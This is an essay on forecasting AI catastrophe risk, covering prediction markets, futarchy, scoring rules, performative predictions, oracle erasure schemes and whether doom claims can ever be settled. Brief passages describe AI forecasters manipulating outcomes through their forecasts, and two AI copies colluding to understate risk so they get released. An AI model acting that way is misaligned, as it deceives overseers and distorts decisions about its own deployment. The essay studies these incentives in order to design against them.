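Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. Suppose a forecaster accepts the figures for 2050, considers only these two scenarios and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. The overall risk is then 2%. If benchmark results raise the chance of rapid progress to 75%, the risk rises to 4%, and if rapid progress is certain, the risk is still only 5%. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25% must therefore disagree about what rapid progress leads to, and benchmark results can't settle that disagreement. This conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger argument that present data cannot decide between theories of doom at all.

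The panel has updated only a little. Experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's questions also cover smaller disasters that could settle a bet. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Another question asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the company had already released the models.

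### Betting against a model's contradictions

AI models now make forecasts too, and a tester can ask them thousands of related questions in an afternoon. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the answers to test the models immediately, with an imaginary bettor who knows nothing about the world and looks only for contradictions. Suppose a model gives 1% to "AI causes a catastrophe by 2050" and, when asked separately, 95% to "AI causes no catastrophe by 2050". At those odds, a bet that pays $1 if the first statement is true costs 1 cent, and the same bet on the second costs 95 cents. The bettor buys both for 96 cents and, because exactly one of the statements must be true, is certain to make 4 cents.

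The study measures such contradictions with a scoring rule instead of tickets. The bettor replaces the model's two answers with a consistent pair and collects the improvement in the score. The bettor chooses the pair that makes the worst-case improvement as large as possible. If the model gives *p* to a statement and *q* to its negation, the guaranteed profit under the logarithmic rule is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p\,(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

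This measure is 0.016 for answers of 1% and 95%, and the corrected probability of catastrophe is about 2.3%. A model that gave 48% for both statements would lose the same 4 cents on tickets but score only 0.0016 on this measure, because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily.

Other checks compare a statement with its paraphrase, or the probability that two events both happen with the probability of each. The study compared the bettor's profits with the models' accuracy on questions whose answers were already known. More consistent models tended to be more accurate. This correlation makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy, but it may only mean that more capable models are better at both. The study also released a set of questions that resolve in 2028.

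The study's ArbitrageForecaster uses a model's contradictions to correct its answers, replacing inconsistent probabilities with the bettor's consistent ones. One pass doesn't guarantee consistency, because the tool corrects the probability of a catastrophe by asking the model for the probability of no catastrophe, and that second answer also needs correcting. To do this, the tool asks about the negation of "no catastrophe". The model may word or answer this third question differently from the first. Repeating the process can remove the remaining contradictions, and with them the bettor's profit, but it adds no new information about catastrophes.

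The institute's own AI forecasts show how little consistency settles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median of four leading models. In September 2026, its figures and the experts' forecasts from earlier in the year were:

| Over 10% of humanity dies | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
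| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Because of AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Both columns pass the obvious checks. The risk from AI never exceeds the risk from all causes, and neither risk falls as the deadline gets later. A bettor who looks only for contradictions among these figures can't make money from either column, even though one column's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the other's.

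The case for trusting the models' forecasts rests on their record elsewhere. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which a conditional tree depends on, in a test about a year earlier. It adds that AI forecasters, like human ones, have kept underestimating AI. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. In September, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them.

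AI forecasts are cheap, so AI models could also serve as the many later forecasters that a self-resolving market needs. But models trained on much the same text are unlikely to provide independent evidence, and a market made up of them could produce a confident forecast based on a mistake they all share.

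## Forecasts that depend on a decision or change the outcome

A government considering a pause in the training of larger AI models needs to know the chance of serious harm both with a pause and without one. Only one of these probabilities can be tested, because the government will either pause or not. The forecasts may also influence the decision or the harm itself, which gives a forecaster who wants a high score a reason to steer events.

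### Conditional markets

A conditional market sells tickets that count only if a stated condition holds. For example, a ticket might pay 1 dollar if AI causes at least 10 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2030, on condition that the United States and China agree to a pause by the end of 2027. A buyer pays 16.4 cents. If there is no pause, the buyer gets the 16.4 cents back. If there is one, the buyer receives 1 dollar if the damage occurs and nothing otherwise. At a price of *q*, the buyer's expected gain is

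$$P(\text{pause})\,\bigl[P(\text{harm}\mid\text{pause})-q\bigr]$$

which is zero when *q* is the probability of harm given a pause. (This ignores the possibility, discussed earlier, that money is worth more to the bettor if the pause happens.)

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, gets the same price from ordinary tickets. An exchange splits one dollar into four tickets, exactly one of which will pay:

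| | Pause | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.0328 | 0.0464 |
| No harm | 0.1672 | 0.7536 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Dividing the price of harm by the total in each column gives a 16.4% probability of harm with a pause and 5.8% without one. An official who used these prices to decide whether to pause would conclude that a pause nearly triples the risk.

Yet the same prices fit a world in which a pause halves the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next models are dangerous, and the governments will see secret test results before deciding. They will pause with probability 80% if the models are dangerous and 5% if they are not. The chances of harm are:

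| | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 20% | 40% |
| Other models | 2% | 4% |
| Average over both | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The bottom row gives the risk if the governments imposed or ruled out a pause regardless of the test results. The market gives 16.4% instead of 5.6% because a pause would be evidence that the models are dangerous, as they are in four out of five cases with a pause. The bettors' price is correct, since anyone who sold the conditional ticket for 5.6 cents would lose money on average.

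The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* was an early general statement of this problem. Dynomight's post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a market on whether nuclear war would occur if Donald Trump ordered a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Bettors would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting, but also what else a president who gave such an order might do.

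### Why honest forecasts need random decisions

A decision maker who promises to follow the forecasts no longer acts on secret information, but gives the forecasters a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because only the forecast for the chosen option is scored and the expert hasn't improved that one. The expert does better by claiming that wind has no chance. The company then chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

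Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the company will certainly reject, any given forecast has the same expected reward for both of them, so the payments can't make each expert prefer their own honest forecast.

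If every option does have a chance, scaling up the payments solves the problem. Let *d* be the probability of choosing an option and *s* the ordinary score for the forecast about it. The decision maker pays *s*/*d* if that option is chosen, so its contribution to the expert's expected reward is

$$d\times\frac{s}{d}=s$$

The expert can no longer gain by making one option more likely than another. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any.

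If an option is chosen one time in 1,000, its payments must be 1,000 times as large, and the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of a substitute measure instead, so the decision maker can choose without a lottery. For an AI model, the substitute might be its result on a safety test that will happen whether or not the developer releases the model. This helps only if the test result predicts well how the model would behave after release.

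A lottery over a possibly catastrophic release is unacceptable even at long odds. Suppose forecasters think a model has a 30% chance of killing everyone if released, and the developer must still release it with probability 1 in 10,000 to keep the forecasts honest. The lottery then carries a 3 in 100,000 chance of extinction, or 240,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. Lowering the odds further would require proportionally larger payments, which nobody could collect if the release killed everyone. The developer would also struggle to convince forecasters that it would follow through on the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random.

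Randomly *withholding* a model is much safer. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes a market would otherwise have approved. A developer could randomly hold back one in twenty models it was about to release, though this would cause some delay. According to Hanson, this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but the estimates for changes that go ahead could still be biased. For an AI developer, the estimates that could still be biased are those of how dangerous a release would be.

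### Can markets guide decisions at all?

Hanson calls government by conditional markets futarchy. In 2025 and 2026 he and several critics argued about whether it could work even in principle. In Dynomight's main example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per ticket on that coin if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Suppose traders will learn which way coin B lands before the market closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get refunds. If it always lands heads, they will collect $1 per ticket. A ticket on B is therefore a good purchase at any price below $1, even though A is more likely to land heads on present information.

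*Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, by Hanson, recounts that when Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders did bid B far above A, but the prices matched the coins' real chances by the time the market closed. Hanson accepts that prices are biased when information arrives after people bet but before the decision. To remedy this, he proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the moment of decision just beforehand. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would open a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option.

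A commenter on Dynomight's post offers a related defence. Someone who overpays for an unlikely option risks little because they expect a refund, but once the option looks likely to win, they risk having to keep an overpriced ticket. On this view, the prices of options that will probably lose are unreliable, but the market may still choose the best option.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise even when the market makes the decision itself. Suppose a giant bronze bull in Times Square would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that the market would approve the bull only in good times, tickets conditional on approval will be worth more, and the market will approve it. A bailout or a pause in AI development could be rejected for the opposite reason, because its approval would suggest that a crisis was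 coming. I think the theorem of Chen and colleagues helps explain how such a belief could last. Once traders expect approval, they expect tickets conditional on rejection to be refunded, so nobody can make money by correcting those tickets' prices.

There is little practical evidence. The essay cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on how well customers would like new car features if Ford tested them. Features with low market prices still turned out to be overpriced, perhaps because traders reasoned that Ford would only test a feature that had some merit. But Ford may also have cancelled some of these markets instead of settling them at zero, which would produce the same pattern.

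Critics and defenders also disagree about occasionally making decisions at random, which *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* offers as a solution. If bets count only when the decision was made at random, the decision gives no information about the world. But a bet that counts one time in 1,000 needs stakes 1,000 times as large to be worth making. One suggestion is to run 1,000 markets and count only one, chosen at random, so that traders can use the same money in all of them. This works only if the organisers are willing to make any of the 1,000 decisions at random.

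Hanson's conditions would be hard to meet for a pause in AI development. Officials would have to publish secret test results or let people who had seen them trade, and governments rarely decide at a moment fixed in advance. Dynomight would still run conditional markets but treat their prices as one piece of evidence among others, like observational statistics. That seems right to me for a pause.

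### When a forecast changes its own probability

Suppose a company will spend more on safeguards if a published forecast of harm is higher. Write *f*(*p*) for the real probability of harm after someone announces *p*, and let

$$f(p)=0.2-0.6\,p$$

until it reaches zero. If the forecaster announces 20%, the company adds safeguards and the risk falls to 8%. If the forecaster announces 8%, the company does less and the risk is 15.2%. The only forecast that is still right after its publication is a fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. Here that is 0.2/1.6, or 12.5%.

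A scoring rule doesn't necessarily reward the fixed point. The expected quadratic score is now

$$-\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2-f(p)\,\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)$$

If forecasts have no effect on events, the forecaster can change only the first term, which penalises inaccuracy. A forecaster who can influence the event through the forecast can also improve the second term, by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1.

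| Announced risk | Real risk afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −0.200 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | −0.109 |
| 22.7% | 6.4% | −0.086 |
| 33.3% | 0% | −0.111 |

A forecaster scores best by announcing 22.7%, which is more than three times the resulting risk. Announcing 33.3% would have been safer, since it would have eliminated the risk.

In this example the exaggeration at least makes the company safer than an honest forecast would. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example where the incentive is more dangerous. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability is

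$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of those forecasts would be accurate if published. The quadratic rule gives the same expected score, −0.09, for announcing 10% and for announcing 90%, although depositors would much prefer the 10% forecast. Announcing 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and scores better than either, at −0.054. A forecast that AI companies will abandon safety testing could also make that outcome more likely, because a company that expects its rivals to skip tests has less reason to run its own.

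If the resulting risk is a continuous function *f* of the published forecast, then *f* has at least one fixed point, where the forecast equals the risk. A safety threshold can make *f* discontinuous. Suppose a company cancels a deployment if the forecast risk is 10% or more. The actual risk is 20% if it goes ahead and 1% if it cancels. A forecast below 10% leads to a risk of 20%, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 1%, so no published forecast can be right. The forecaster scores best by announcing 10%, which is ten times the resulting risk. The company could restore a fixed point by deciding at random when the forecast is close to the threshold, but it would then sometimes go ahead with a deployment that has a 20% risk.

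Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an interior fixed point, meaning one that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A forecaster might lose millions of dollars for an error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. If there are several fixed points, the rules also favour either the highest or the lowest, even when a different one would be better for the public. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts this close to the truth.

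They also consider training a forecaster repeatedly on the results of its last forecast, without rewarding it for influencing those results. In the safeguards example, the forecasts would start at 0%, move to 20%, 8%, 15.2% and so on, and settle at 12.5%. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts just below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts just above 60% ends at 90%. The forecaster has no incentive to cause a run but may still cause one by accident.

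### Removing the incentive to influence events

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an AI's forecast only when nobody reads it. (An oracle is an AI that only answers questions.) Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Otherwise people read the answer and the AI gets no reward. With *I* equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

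$$R=I\times S(F,o)$$

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, *F* the quantity in question and *o* the answer. The AI does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody sees its answer. If a company that hears nothing adds no safeguards, the AI in the safeguards example would report 20%. The company would then act on the warning and cut the risk to 8%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should negate themselves in this way.

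Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies. When the public saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A small neural network trained only on cases where the forecast was erased learned to predict those cases almost perfectly, but its error never disappeared on cases where the forecast was published. People who use such forecasts have to remember that they predict what would happen if no forecast were published.

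The erased cases have to be real, so if the company hides one warning in 100, it goes ahead at the full 20% risk in that case. It could not accept this if the outcome were a catastrophe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in a world that the AI imagines while planning, so the answers depend on how accurate that imagined world is. The scheme can also fail if people respond to an erasure by asking a second AI the same question, because the first will then forecast what happens after people read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that safety depends on exactly which imagined world the AI uses and on how several oracles interact.

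Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete. Each predicts what would happen under every option, and each receives its own score for the chosen option minus its rival's:

$$R_1=s(p_1,x)-s(p_2,x)$$

Suppose a decision maker must choose between two options with success rates of 50% and 25%. Under the logarithmic rule, a single forecaster expects a score of −0.69 if the decision maker picks the better option and −0.56 if they pick the worse one, because its result is easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore gain by claiming that the better option would succeed only 20% of the time, which steers the decision maker to the worse one. Adding a rival forecaster removes this incentive. Hudson's decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so an honest rival who says 50% gets the better option chosen, and the liar expects to lose 0.22 to the rival. If one forecaster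 instead exaggerates the merits of a bad option, the rival wins by forecasting that option honestly.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses the best option and receives honest forecasts for it, without randomising the decision. Decision makers who also want honest forecasts for other options can randomise among those they would be willing to take, so they never have to risk a catastrophic one. The forecast for a catastrophic option therefore goes untested, which is a drawback for anyone trying to estimate the risk of releasing a dangerous model.

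The proofs also assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In small simulations with eight options and eight outcomes, competitive training kept models from learning manipulation and reduced it in models that had already learned it, even when the two forecasts differed. But two copies of an AI with a shared goal of being released could understate the risk together without lowering their scores. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* still lists as an open problem what to reward when a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts.

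### Bettors who cause the event

A bettor may also be able to influence the outcome directly. Suppose a ticket costs 1 cent and pays 1 dollar if an AI system causes a major blackout, and someone could cause the blackout at a personal cost of 1 million dollars, including the risk of punishment. Each ticket would bring a profit of 99 cents, so they could cover that cost by buying about 1.01 million tickets for about 10,100 dollars. The less likely people think an event is, the less money a bettor needs to profit from causing it. An exchange could limit how many tickets anyone can hold, but a bettor with many accounts could get around the limit.

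Other bettors might buy influence over a decision. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes Pork, Inc., a bad contractor competing for a government contract. Bets count only in the 1% of cases where officials choose at random. In the rest, officials usually follow the prices. By keeping its own price high, Pork wins the contract about 79% of the time and risks its stake only 0.5% of the time. For a contract worth $1 million, it could stake up to about $158 million and still expect to break even. A better-informed trader could bet against Pork but would rarely collect. An AI company seeking permission to deploy a model could use the same tactic. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes similar attacks on markets that decide whether to adopt proposals, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen the proposals.

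Some payment rules instead reward forecasters for taking only helpful actions. Chen and colleagues mention 2009 work by Shi and others on such rules for experts who can affect the future. A simple version for AI would let developers sell tickets on harm from their own systems but not buy them. A developer that has sold a million tickets loses a million dollars if the harm occurs, so it has a reason to prevent the harm, but also a reason to hide it from whoever settles the tickets.

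## Claims for which no bet can be settled

The protocols described so far all pay out on either the claim itself or a substitute, such as a later forecast. Some claims about AI safety cannot be settled this way, even with an honest judge and patient bettors. They may use undefined words, or they may be precise but concern an endless future that no finite record can decide. People may also agree on exactly what would count as doom but hold rival theories that fit the present evidence equally well, so no evidence available today can test their probabilities.

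### Tickets on a judge's verdict

Suppose an exchange sells a ticket that pays 1 dollar if "humanity loses control of AI by 2035" and appoints a judge to decide. Traders think the judge will adopt one of three definitions:

| Definition of losing control | Chance the judge adopts it | Chance it happens by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI runs on outside servers for a week without permission | 50% | 40% |
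| Operators fail to shut an AI down for a month | 30% | 10% |
| No government or company can overrule AI systems on important matters | 20% | 1% |

The fair price of the ticket is

$$0.5\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.01=0.232$$

or about 23 cents, which isn't the probability of any of the three events. If the exchange replaces the judge with one who always uses the strictest definition, the price drops to 1 cent, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. A bettor who has studied the judge's past rulings could also beat a Forecaster who knows far more about AI.

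"Safe" and "aligned" are harder still, because people may reject every definition on such a list. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) discusses a similar claim, "Bob committed the crime". No future observation will directly reveal whether Bob did it. A ticket could pay out on the result of an investigation, but the question seems to be about something beyond that result, as *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, a plainer account of the same work, objects. It suggests that people care about Bob's guilt because it is relevant to things they can observe, such as whether the murder rate would fall if he were in jail.

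Whether a model is aligned bears on whether it will sabotage code or mislead its testers, and people can bet on each of these behaviours. To settle a bet on alignment itself, somebody would still have to decide which behaviours count towards it, and how much. Careful wording can remove the judge's discretion, as Caplan's did when he bet that biological humans would still be on the Earth's surface, but the odds then apply only to what the wording covers.

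### Verifiable and falsifiable claims

Suppose everyone agrees, for any given day, whether humanity controls its future. Some claims about an endless series of days are still easier to bet on than others. A claim is verifiable if people will eventually find out that it is true, if it is, and falsifiable if they will eventually find out that it is false, if it is. "Humanity will one day lose control" is verifiable, and "humanity will never lose control" is falsifiable.

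An exchange can sell tickets on both verifiable and falsifiable claims. A ticket on a verifiable claim pays 1 dollar when the event that verifies it occurs. For a falsifiable claim, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh reverse the order by having the seller pay the buyer 1 dollar at once, which the buyer returns if the event that falsifies the claim occurs. Someone who pays 90 cents for a ticket on the claim that humanity will never lose control makes 10 cents if humanity keeps control forever, and loses 90 cents otherwise.

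These terms leave out interest. If money earns 5% a year, the use of a dollar for 20 years is worth 62 cents, so a buyer who was certain that humanity would lose control in 20 years could still pay up to 62 cents for the ticket on "never". Requiring the buyer to return the dollar with interest would fix this.

Extinction is verifiable in principle, since it would happen on a definite day and an observer on another planet could confirm it. Tickets that pay out on extinction fail because nobody would be left to collect. A claim with a deadline is also falsifiable, since "extinction by 2100" would be false if anyone were alive in 2101.

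But P(doom) usually also covers other permanent disasters, and permanence is much harder to settle. Take the claim that after some date humanity never recovers control. With *c*(*t*) equal to 1 if humanity is in control on day *t* and 0 if it is not, the claim is

$$\exists x\;\forall y>x:\; c(y)=0$$

or "there is a day *x* such that on all later days *y* humanity is not in control". However long humanity has been without control, it might recover tomorrow, so no record verifies the claim. No record falsifies it either, because people who are in control today might lose it for good next year.

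An exchange could treat a loss of control as permanent once it had lasted 50 years, but the bet would then be on a different claim. Suppose humanity had a 1% chance of regaining control each year. It would eventually regain control with probability 1, yet the 50-year ticket would pay out after 61% of losses.

### Why no rule gets every history right

An exchange might instead revise the ticket's value every day. Let $v_t$ be the value, between 0 and 1, that its rule assigns after looking at the record up to day *t*. The value should approach 1 if humanity loses control for good and 0 otherwise. For any such rule, an adversary can construct a history on which it fails:

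1. Humanity loses control and does not recover. If this continued forever, the claim would be true, so $v_t$ must at some point rise above 0.9.
2. The next day, humanity recovers control for one day and then loses it again.
3. If no other recovery followed, the claim would again be true, so $v_t$ must again rise above 0.9. When it does, humanity recovers for another day.
4. The adversary repeats this without end.

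Humanity recovers infinitely often in this history, so the claim is false and the value should approach 0, but the value instead rises above 0.9 infinitely often.

Like Dawid's Reality, the adversary waits for each forecast before choosing the outcome. More computing power would not help the rule, because the proof holds however the rule computes its values. A rule can still work on many histories. For example, a rule that gives 1 on every day that humanity lacks control and 0 on every other day is right about every permanent loss. It fails only if humanity keeps losing and recovering control forever.

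A Forecaster who has a complete probability model of the future and keeps updating on the record can also expect the probability of permanent loss to approach 1 or 0, whichever is correct. The histories in which this fails have a total probability of zero under the model, so the result reassures only people who accept the model.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use an endless checkerboard to show how daily checks can mislead. The lowest square in column 1 is black, the lowest two in column 2 are black, and so on, and all the other squares are white. Someone checks whether any column is black all the way up by looking at a corner of the board that grows by one row and one column a day. On day *t* the corner is *t* squares high, so column *t* looks entirely black. The answer is therefore yes every day, although no column is black all the way up.

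They also prove a more general result, which classifies claims by how many alternating layers of "there is" and "for all" they contain. The recovery claim has two. Their lemma says that no computable procedure works for every sentence with four layers, whether it is meant to produce:

- a ticket value that approaches 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, or
- a score for a stated probability *p* that approaches ln *p* if the sentence is true and ln(1 − *p*) if it is false.

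The statement that a ticket's value approaches 1 has only three layers, so a procedure that always worked would turn every four-layer sentence into an equivalent three-layer one. That contradicts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. Replacing the ticket with a scoring rule therefore doesn't help. For claims about a history that unfolds day by day, the adversary's construction shows that even two layers are too many.

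Some claims about failure rates have the same problem. "Over an endless series of tasks, this agent's failure rate will settle at 1 in 1,000" means that, for any margin of error, the observed rate will eventually come within that margin of 1 in 1,000 and stay there. A Sceptic can bet against the rate one task at a time, but no finite number of tasks can settle the claim.

### A game of naming dates

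Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose betting on a game instead, adapted from one that the logician Jaakko Hintikka used to explain what sentences mean. A Verifier plays for the claim and a Falsifier plays against it. The Verifier chooses a number for each "there is" in the claim, and the Falsifier chooses one for each "for all". Either player may choose several numbers at once, but only finitely many. When no choices remain, people can check the resulting statement, and the winner gets 1 dollar.

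For the recovery claim, the game could go like this:

1. The Verifier names a date by which humanity will have lost control for good, say the end of 2059. Naming several dates would bring no advantage over naming the latest of them.
2. The Falsifier sees this date and names later days to check, say every day from 2060 to the end of 2099.
3. If humanity is in control on any of those days, the Falsifier gets the dollar. If it is in control on none of them, the Verifier does.

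The exchange can pay out by 2100 at the latest. The Verifier has to move first. If the Falsifier did, the Verifier could name a date after the last day on the Falsifier's list, and there would be nothing left to check.

Traders bid for the right to play each side. If one pays 5 cents to be the Verifier and another pays 95 cents to be the Falsifier, their payments fund the prize and the price of the claim is 5 cents.

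An exchange that tried this would need extra rules. Both players gain by choosing distant dates, since a later date covers more possible losses for the Verifier and a longer list covers more possible recoveries for the Falsifier. Without a limit on dates, they could postpone settlement for thousands of years. The original game also lets a player pass while working out a move. A Falsifier could pass until humanity recovered control and then name that day, or pass forever if it never did. A Verifier who wins, like someone who wins a bet on extinction, may also have no use for the money.

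### What the game's price measures

A player can be right about the claim and still lose. Suppose traders expect the players to choose the dates in the example and see five possible futures:

| Future | Probability | Claim | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity keeps control, or regains it for good before 2060 | 90% | False | Falsifier |
| It loses control for good before 2060 | 4% | True | Verifier |
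| It loses control for good after 2060, having been in control on some of the named days | 2% | True | Falsifier |
| It keeps losing and regaining control, including on some of the named days | 3% | False | Falsifier |
| It keeps losing and regaining control, but never has it on the named days | 1% | False | Verifier |

The claim has a 6% probability of being true, but the Verifier has only a 5% chance of winning, so the fair price is 5 cents. The Verifier loses in the third future because the date it names is too early, and wins in the last because the Falsifier's list is too short.

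*Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable* interprets the price as the probability that "we will construct" a winning choice, so evidence matters only if it helps somebody win. A researcher might be certain that humanity will eventually lose control for good, but have no idea whether this will take a century or 10,000 years. If the exchange accepts no dates after 2200, this researcher should pay very little for the Verifier's side, despite giving the claim a probability of 1.

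The cost of finding good dates also affects the price. If this research costs the Falsifier 2 cents per ticket, the Falsifier will pay only 93 cents, and anyone who wants to be the Verifier must pay 7 cents. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest a separate market in strategies, so that people could see these costs and adjust the price to account for them.

In an idealised market where every efficient program eventually gets to trade and play, the price of each claim provably settles. It approaches 1 if some program can win as the Verifier against every opposing program, and 0 if some program can do so as the Falsifier. For all other claims, the proof shows only that the price settles at some value. According to a plainer account of the result, that value might depend on the order in which the programs enter the market.

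The ordinary probability that something ever happens is the limit, as *N* grows, of the probability that it happens by year *N*. The impossibility lemma implies that the game's final prices cannot follow this rule for every claim, so they are not ordinary probabilities. Logical induction also prices claims of this kind, but it pays out on proofs, and nobody has a formal theory that could prove what humanity will do.

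### Theories that fit the same evidence

A deadline makes "extinction by 2100" precise and falsifiable, but it doesn't help anyone test the probability someone assigns it today. The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that present evidence can't test that probability either, even with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value given the evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because ordinary observations of orbits lead everyone towards the same figure.

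The first of the argument's three main premises is that a framework, like a programming language, makes some theories short to state and others long, and that shorter theories start with higher probabilities. For example, the theory that AI will deceive its makers is short to state in a framework built around alignment, while the theory that governments and companies will adapt may be shorter in one built around institutions.

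The second premise is that both theories predict the same data up to now. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{doom theory}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{safety theory}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{doom theory})}{P(\text{safety theory})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{doom theory})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{safety theory})}$$

If the last fraction is 1, the odds don't change. Suppose the doom theory gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and the safety theory gives 1%. Someone whose framework starts with odds of 8 to 1 for the doom theory has an overall P(doom) of 80%, while someone whose framework starts with odds of 8 to 1 against it has an overall P(doom) of 11%. Both will keep these estimates however much data they share.

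The third premise is that some evidence moves the two sides in opposite directions. The essay's example is a new model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who fears misaligned AI concludes that capabilities are growing faster than control and raises P(doom), while someone who trusts institutions expects the warning to bring regulation and lowers it. The gap between their estimates then fluctuates instead of shrinking.

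The essay calls precise percentages for such risks an illusion, but it does not treat all numbers as equally good. People can translate theories from one framework into another, and the length of the translation limits how far the starting odds can differ. The essay adds that "permanent loss of humanity's potential" has the same structure as the recovery claim, so any program that sorts simulated futures into doom and not doom must stop after a finite time and will misclassify some of them.

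Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which fails for some theories of doom. For example, one theory might give a disaster that would leave witnesses a 5% chance every year, while another gives it 0.01%. After 50 years without the disaster, the evidence would favour the second theory by about 13 to 1. The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the starting odds unchanged holds only for theories that put the danger beyond a level of capability that AI has not yet reached.

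### The planet that no meteor had hit

A commenter on the essay imagines an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a moon-sized one heading straight for them, and they know enough physics and geology to work out what will happen. The commenter thinks we can likewise learn about AI doom from what we already know of algorithms, economics and geopolitics, because both sides base their arguments on models of how these things work.

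The essay accepts the planet example. The planet's inhabitants have seen gravity act on many other objects, so they know the mechanism and need only measure the meteor's path. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. According to the essay, if a theory that predicts doom and a theory that predicts safety both explain everything observed so far, even a perfect reasoner would lack the data to choose between them.

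The reply is right if the two theories predicted the data equally well. But theories that account for the data now may have given it very different probabilities beforehand. Suppose the safety theory had given a 60% chance to each of ten independent observations and the doom theory 30%. The ten observations together would shift the odds toward the safety theory by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The two people who began at 80% and 11% would end up at 1.7% and 1.0%.

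Nobody can calculate this factor if both sides fit their theories to the observations afterwards. The essay's remedy is for them to agree beforehand on precursors and on which way each precursor should move their probabilities, much as a conditional tree requires.

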